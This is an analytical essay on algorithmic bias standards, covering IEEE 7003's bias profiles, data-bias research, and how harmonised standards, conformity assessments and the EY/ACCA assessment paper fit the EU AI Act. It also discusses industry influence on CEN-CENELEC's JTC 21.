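The measured gap is 3 points, give or take about 9, so the true gap could easily exceed the limit of 5. To reduce the margin of error to 2 points, the retailer would need nearly 4,000 volunteers in each group. A careful team would record this in the profile instead of claiming that the system had met its limit, and might rely more on replayed sessions, which are easy to run in large numbers.

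### Why there is no fixed limit

The retailer itself chose the 5-point limit. IEEE 7003 sets no threshold for acceptable bias, prescribes no method for reducing bias and offers no certificate to organisations that follow the standard.

There are good reasons not to set a threshold. A rule that every group must get equally good results would rule out the prostate app. A gap of 5 points may be tolerable in shoe recommendations but terrible in cancer screening. A system that meets a limit on one measure of fairness may have to fail on another, as the court tool showed. The working group, a few dozen volunteers mostly from rich countries, would also have had little authority to choose one number for everyone. In November 2022 it even decided against defining bias in the document that set the project's scope, to avoid restricting how people could use the standard.

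The context argument is a less convincing reason for not prescribing any remedies. Koene and colleagues wrote that the best solution depends on context and that research was moving quickly, so they planned to list types of method and link to current work. But general techniques can be useful without being compulsory. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC completed a document on treating unwanted bias, ISO/IEC TS 12791, shortly before IEEE 7003 came out. It provides various techniques, according to a news release carried by Publicnow (2024). A developer who has found a problem might well want both documents.

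IEEE 7003 is still more practical than a statement of principles. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, has issued several such statements. Koene represented IEEE's ethics initiative at a panel on algorithmic accountability that the society's US policy arm held in September 2017. When the ACM published new principles in 2022, the P7003 working group noted that they gave special weight to discrimination but included no guidance on how to achieve what they recommended. (UnBias' *Comment on IEEE Standard for Algorithm Bias Considerations* (2017) has a title that suggests a review of the draft by the society's panel. It is an automatic notice that one UnBias post had linked to another, and it contains no criticism of the standard.)

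The main objection to the standard's design is that a company can document a poor choice and still conform. Suppose the retailer had set its limit at 15 points instead of 5. The first version of its system, with a gap of 12 points, would have passed. The team could have justified keeping time on page with an operational reason, that removing it would reduce sales, and released the system. Its profile would be complete even though customers with impaired vision would still get worse suggestions.

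Judging by the Bot Populi interview, Koene would answer that someone outside the company should see the justification. He wanted developers to explain how they had collected and checked their data, why their criteria were appropriate, and how they knew that a borrowed system would work in its new setting. He wanted these explanations documented and made available to regulators, campaign groups and the public. Professionals such as journalists would review them on behalf of users, who could not evaluate every system themselves.

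This is a reasonable answer if outsiders can read the profile. A regulator who found the 15-point limit could ask why the retailer chose it, and a written record would make it hard for the company to claim it hadn't known about the gap. For the same reason, a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody writes down anything embarrassing. If the profile stays inside the company, it mainly helps developers who already want to do well. The standard would be more demanding if someone independent of the development team had to approve the limits, ideally after hearing from the people the gap disadvantages.

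Koene and colleagues recognised the risk of box-ticking in 2018. They planned background sections on law, psychology and culture so that designers would understand why the checks mattered. They also planned an annex of cases in which systems had gone wrong, including a beauty contest judged by an algorithm that appeared to favour lighter skin. A participant with experience of how industry uses standards had suggested the annex to persuade companies. Such material may well help teams that want to reduce bias, but it gives reluctant teams no new reason to change their products.

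Certification might have supplied some outside pressure. According to the 2017 scope, certification under the standard would let developers show users and regulators that they had followed up-to-date best practices. By November 2022 the working group was discussing whether to remove the word "certification", on the grounds that certification is not a goal of standards. The published purpose, given in full in IEEE (2025), still mentions "certification-oriented processes" but no longer includes a promise of certification.

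IEEE runs a separate certification programme, now called CertifAIEd. According to Bot Populi's profile of Koene, IEEE asked him to lead its expert group on bias. A company that says it follows IEEE 7003 has not necessarily gone through the certification programme.

When the standard was published, Horizon Digital Economy Research released a statement from Koene saying that the standard would provide the accountability needed to show that algorithms are free of "negative bias" against protected groups. The statement is in the future tense and uses the vocabulary of 2017, so he may have made it years earlier. Either way, it overstates what the standard can do, because a system can have an excellent bias profile and still be biased. The profile can show only what a company looked for, what it found and why it went ahead.

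### Measuring bias in the data

A developer who follows the standard still has to decide what to measure. The Fast Mode article says bias typically occurs when the training data contain much more information about some groups than others, but recent research suggests that this imbalance is often not the main problem.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven datasets on subjects such as income, reoffending and skin conditions. They removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group, changed some of the group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, which they call label bias, and varied the strength of proxies for group membership. They then tested the resulting models on unaltered data.

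A lender might have records of 200 women, 100 of whom repaid their loans. Removing half the women at random leaves less data about women, but that data is still roughly accurate. Changing 40% of the favourable outcomes keeps all 200 women in the data but records 40 who repaid as having defaulted. A model trained on these altered records learns that women repay less often than they do. Even if the lender leaves gender out, the model can apply this error through proxies (variables that correlate with gender).

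Ceccon and colleagues found that underrepresentation led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume, while label bias combined with proxies could be far more harmful. If the retailer's system still wrongly counted long page times as interest, collecting more shopping records from customers with impaired vision might not help. A data section that recorded only the number of customers in each group would not show this problem.

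The same researchers propose a "Data Bias Profile", a set of measurements of particular biases in a dataset. It is much narrower than the IEEE profile, and a developer could include it in that profile's data section. In a case study, it helped predict when models were likely to discriminate and when attempts to make them fairer would be useful. The researchers call it a preliminary proof of concept. They tested it on datasets popular in fairness research and treated the original outcomes as correct, which is questionable for records of reoffending.

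### Use since publication

There is little evidence that organisations use IEEE 7003. The law firm DLA Piper suggested in February 2025 that companies could use parts of it to help them comply with AI laws in the EU and Colorado, although following it creates no legal presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. This suggests some professional interest in the standard, but does not show that the firm's clients have adopted it.

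Modulos' *Contributing to IEEE on Algorithmic Bias* (2026) reports that the company has built support for IEEE 7003 into the software it sells for managing AI risks, alongside the EU AI Act and two other frameworks. A member of Modulos' advisory board helped write the standard, so the company has an interest in promoting it. The piece does not report how many customers use this part of the software, or whether any of them found and removed a bias as a result.

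## Technical standards and assessments under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the legal force that IEEE 7003 lacks, but it contains little technical detail. A company that sells credit-scoring software, for example, must examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Act doesn't specify which tests the company should run, or how big a gap between groups is too big. The EU relies on harmonised standards to fill in such details.

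### How a standard gains legal effect

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, along with sorting CVs and scoring exams. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how the requirements for such systems lead to standards:

1. The Act sets a requirement, such as good data governance.
2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write a standard that covers it. It has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and conformity assessment.
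3. The two bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. Experts join through their national standards bodies.
4. The Commission compares the finished standard with the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches each legal requirement to clauses in the standard.
5. A company that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers.

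The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the regulator, who has to show that the credit-scoring company's system breaks the Act. Without it, the company would have to prove from scratch that it complies. Companies may use their own methods instead, but the extra cost and trouble usually lead them to follow the standard, according to *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Germany's Weizenbaum Institute.

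### Who checks the system

A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. Tadema (2026), in *Compliance You Cannot Demonstrate Is Compliance You Do Not Have*, stresses that this is not an ethical review. It is a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. (Willy Tadema advises the Dutch government on AI and helps write the European standards.) The type of system determines who does the checking:

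| High-risk system | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment, exam scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it follows harmonised standards; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | Usually an outside body, under the law for that product |

Berendt and colleagues object that most high-risk systems need only the provider's own check. A regulator can still inspect the provider's documents later, but this helps a person whom the software wrongly refuses a loan only if the regulator carries out the inspection.

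Harmonised standards also affect who assesses biometric systems. A company that follows these standards can assess its own face recogniser, but until they exist it has to use an outside body. A weak standard would therefore set requirements too low and also remove the outside assessment that might have revealed the problem.

### Koene's role and the position of IEEE 7003

Koene helps lead the work on these checks. According to his EY biography for a data protection conference, he is a co-convener of JTC 21's Working Group 2, which deals with "operational aspects". His EY biography for the MWC Barcelona trade fair describes the role more narrowly as co-convening the work on AI conformity assessment. The group is also responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. In February 2026 the European Commission wrote that Small Business Standards, an association representing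 small firms, holds the group's convenorship, so Koene presumably shares the job with its nominee.

IEEE 7003, the standard Koene had worked on earlier, gives no presumption of conformity. IEEE is not one of the three bodies that can write harmonised standards, and the European Commission has not cited IEEE 7003 in the Official Journal. European bodies can adopt some international standards in full, but these must still fit the Act. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, and found it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because "risk" means something different in each. Under the Act, risk means harm to people's health, safety or rights. A bank used to weighing risks against its own objectives might tolerate some wrongful refusals because they cost it little, but Tadema says product safety law does not allow that flexibility.

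A credit-scoring company could still use IEEE 7003 to look for bias and offer its bias profile as evidence, but it would have to explain why that evidence satisfies the Act.

### Accountability and bought-in systems

On Pondering AI in about 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, Koene gave his fullest account of how standards relate to law. He said that standards give developers good procedures for avoiding obvious failures, while regulation safeguards people and society. He added that a company that properly follows harmonised standards is "probably going to be compliant".

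Under the presumption of conformity, a good procedure counts as provisional evidence of a good result, so the reliability of that evidence depends heavily on how well the standard's procedures detect harm.

He also wanted regulators to act before harm occurred. Authorities usually put up a traffic light after an accident shows that a junction is dangerous, but an AI system may affect tens of thousands of people before anyone notices a problem.

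Koene believed accountability belongs to whoever had the power to choose differently. He thought it wrong to blame a data scientist for one line of code if that person had no say in what the system was for or where the company would use it. He thought the people accountable should be senior enough to decide that the company cannot build the system properly and should not build it.

Suppose a bank buys software that the supplier tested on salaried employees, and uses it to assess seasonal farm workers. The bank knows about this use, but the supplier may not. Koene would place much of the accountability on the bank, provided the supplier had told it what the tests covered. The Act as passed instead puts most of the duties for high-risk systems on the provider, although an organisation that repurposes an ordinary AI tool for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

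Koene's principle works less well when one party has the knowledge and another has the power. A small bank may understand its customers well but be unable to inspect the software or find another supplier. By his own test, part of the accountability should then return to the supplier.

### Why intended use misses some harms

Koene praised the Commission's proposal for focusing on intended use, which fits his view that bias depends on context, but he did not want companies to use a stated purpose to avoid responsibility for how their systems are used. If a social media company says its service is for people aged 13 and over, but knows that many users are younger and aims adverts at them, he thought it should protect those children. He also expected companies to guard against likely misuse, as builders put a rail beside a steep staircase. The risk management process that Tadema describes starts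 with both the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse.

His other concern was the harm that builds up over many recommendations. After a loan refusal, an assessor can change one fact in the application and run it again, but a news feed offers nothing so definite to examine. In an invented example, half of the political articles a reader sees favour one party. Each day, in response to the reader's clicks, the system switches 1% of the other articles to ones that favour that party. After $n$ days the party's share is

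$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.99^{n}$$

The share rises by an unnoticeable half a percentage point on the first day and reaches 82% after 100 days. An assessor who examined recommendations one at a time would find nothing wrong. Simulating several months of use would reveal the change, but somebody would still have to decide how much change is acceptable.

On Pondering AI, Koene called the question of who should decide what a reader ought to have seen "very thorny" and had no answer to it. He was firmer in arguing that a platform that chooses what goes on the front page cannot disclaim editorial responsibility on the grounds that other people wrote the articles.

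The Act does little about news feeds. Its high-risk list includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but a news feed is normally intended to keep people reading, and any effect on their politics is a side effect. The focus on intended use, which Koene liked, therefore makes it harder for the Act to address the accumulated harm he worried about. The EU addresses that harm mainly through the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess risks such as effects on public debate.

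### The EY and ACCA paper

In 2025 Koene was one of seven authors of EY's *AI assessments*, a policy paper written with the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA). Six of the seven worked for EY. They use "assessment" to cover what other people call audits, assurance or certification, and they distinguish three kinds:

- Governance assessments look at whether an organisation has suitable policies, processes and staff. At a bank, an assessor might ask who has the authority to switch the scoring software off.
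- Conformity assessments look at whether a system complies with laws, standards or other rules. The check required by the EU AI Act is one example.
- Performance assessments measure how well a system does its job, including its accuracy and whether it discriminates. An assessor might compare how often the software rejects men and women who would have repaid. This is difficult, because the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have done so.

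The kinds overlap, but a bank that passed only a governance assessment could have excellent committees and a discriminatory scoring system.

According to the paper, many assessment schemes do not make clear what the assessment is for, what it covers, which methods and criteria apply, or who is qualified to do it. New York City's Local Law 144 is relatively precise. It requires an independent auditor to calculate how often a hiring tool selects people of different races, ethnicities and sexes, or how it scores them. By contrast, the G7's code of conduct for AI does not specify what an assessor should examine or who the assessor should be.

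If a scheme calls for "fairness" without defining it, two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same software, much as ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS did. AI systems also change, so a favourable assessment may be out of date a few months later. If a system's outputs vary, a second assessor may not be able to reproduce the first assessment.

The authors suggest that businesses consider assessments even where no law requires them, and decide which kind they need and whether an outsider should do them. They advise policymakers to define the purpose and criteria of assessments, explain their limits to the public, help train enough assessors, and keep assessment standards compatible with those of other countries.

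This advice is sensible but rather cautious. The authors observe that people may find outside assessments more credible, but leave open whether any should be compulsory. Berendt and colleagues want mandatory independent audits, repeated over a system's life and involving the communities it affects.

The paper has seven authors, so it is unclear how much of it reflects Koene's own opinion. In a separate signed comment that ACCA published with the paper, he wrote that reliable assessments are "increasingly vital" as organisations move AI from trials into mission-critical uses. The comment does not address whether assessments should be compulsory either.

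### Late standards and new dates

On Pondering AI, Koene said that the Commission wanted harmonised standards ready before the law took effect, so that companies would know what to do. The standards were late, and the EU postponed the rules for credit scoring and similar uses, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) explains that in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

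The EU has since amended the Act to delay the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission estimated that the delay would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Industry groups generally welcomed it, though some wanted a longer one. The consumer organisation BEUC was understandably concerned, since loan applicants will wait 16 months longer for the protection.

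In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards from CEN and CENELEC and found problems with their level of detail and with how they fitted together. By August 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published EN 18286, on quality management. Tadema reports that nearly 400 experts contributed to it and dealt with more than 4,000 comments. The Commission had not yet cited the standard in the Official Journal, so companies that followed it gained no presumption of conformity.

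The Act allows the European Commission to write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it was not planning to do this, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Who should settle questions of rights

Berendt and colleagues object to the whole arrangement, arguing that it hands legal and ethical decisions to unelected private bodies. They quote the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who wrote that standardisation is "arguably where the real rulemaking in the AI Act will occur".

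The Commission responds that it supervises the process. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work as observers, and it can refuse to cite a standard that does not satisfy the Act. The European Parliament or a member state can object after citation, but the Commission decides whether to withdraw the standard. The Commission also says it may not interfere with technical content once a standard meets the legal requirements.

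Technical content is hard to separate from law in standards on bias. The European Commission plans to review the standards against a checklist, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law. A scoring system might, for instance, wrongly reject 8% of creditworthy men and 12% of creditworthy women. If a standard limits this difference, its drafters have effectively decided how much inequality the law permits, but without a limit, as in IEEE 7003, each company decides for itself.

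A Dutch technical agreement on government profiling, NTA 8047, offers a partial solution. As Tadema describes it, an authority must test whether its algorithm particularly affects people with a protected characteristic, such as nationality. If it does, the authority must conclude that this is discrimination unless it has an objective justification. The agreement provides methods for both steps without setting a numerical threshold, and the law still defines discrimination. An authority reluctant to find discrimination could accept a poor justification, but it could not treat the difference between groups as a purely technical matter.

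### Industry influence and the Ombudsman's inquiry

A second objection is that companies dominate the committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies had too much influence in JTC 21. It wanted the EU to publish experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting minutes.

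The European Commission replied that industry's expertise was necessary and that companies are the main users of the standards. It cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence of balance, because an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and a head count does not show who has time to draft the text. The EU subsidises some weaker participants. The consumer association ANEC gets about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but that money has to cover standards on every subject.

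The Commission also resisted publishing working documents. It argued that a draft is not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites the standard, and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), an April letter, accepted that the EU's top court had required access only to finished standards. It added that the court had not ruled on whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants.

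The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more transparent and made several non-binding suggestions. The Commission may soon have a better opportunity to act on them because, as Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, it has proposed a new law to replace the one that governs European standards.

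The finding clears the Commission of mismanagement but does not show whether companies have too much influence. Outsiders cannot judge that without knowing whom the experts work for, and JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed them.

### EY's commercial interest

EY sells the kind of service its paper recommends. In the foreword, a senior EY executive writes that the firm's teams assess AI systems. Wider use of assessments would probably bring them more work. The paper suggests that assessors could follow an existing international standard for assurance work and the accountancy profession's code of ethics. These may be good models, but they suit large accounting firms particularly well.

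Despite EY's commercial interest, the paper is right that unclear criteria and unqualified assessors are real problems. Some of the people calling for stricter rules also have commercial interests. Two of the nine people who wrote the Weizenbaum paper work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a German testing company that could gain from mandatory outside audits. EY's interest is a better reason to doubt its more general claim that assessments can build justified confidence in AI. EY's paper supports that claim with a survey of policies and does not compare assessed systems with unassessed ones.

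Koene helps lead the European work on conformity assessment while his employer sells assessments, which raises a more specific concern. He does not control the result, since the standards need broad agreement and the Commission's approval. He is also a trustee of 5Rights, which takes part in JTC 21 on behalf of children, so his outside ties do not all favour business. Publishing the working group's minutes would let people see what he and the other experts argued for.
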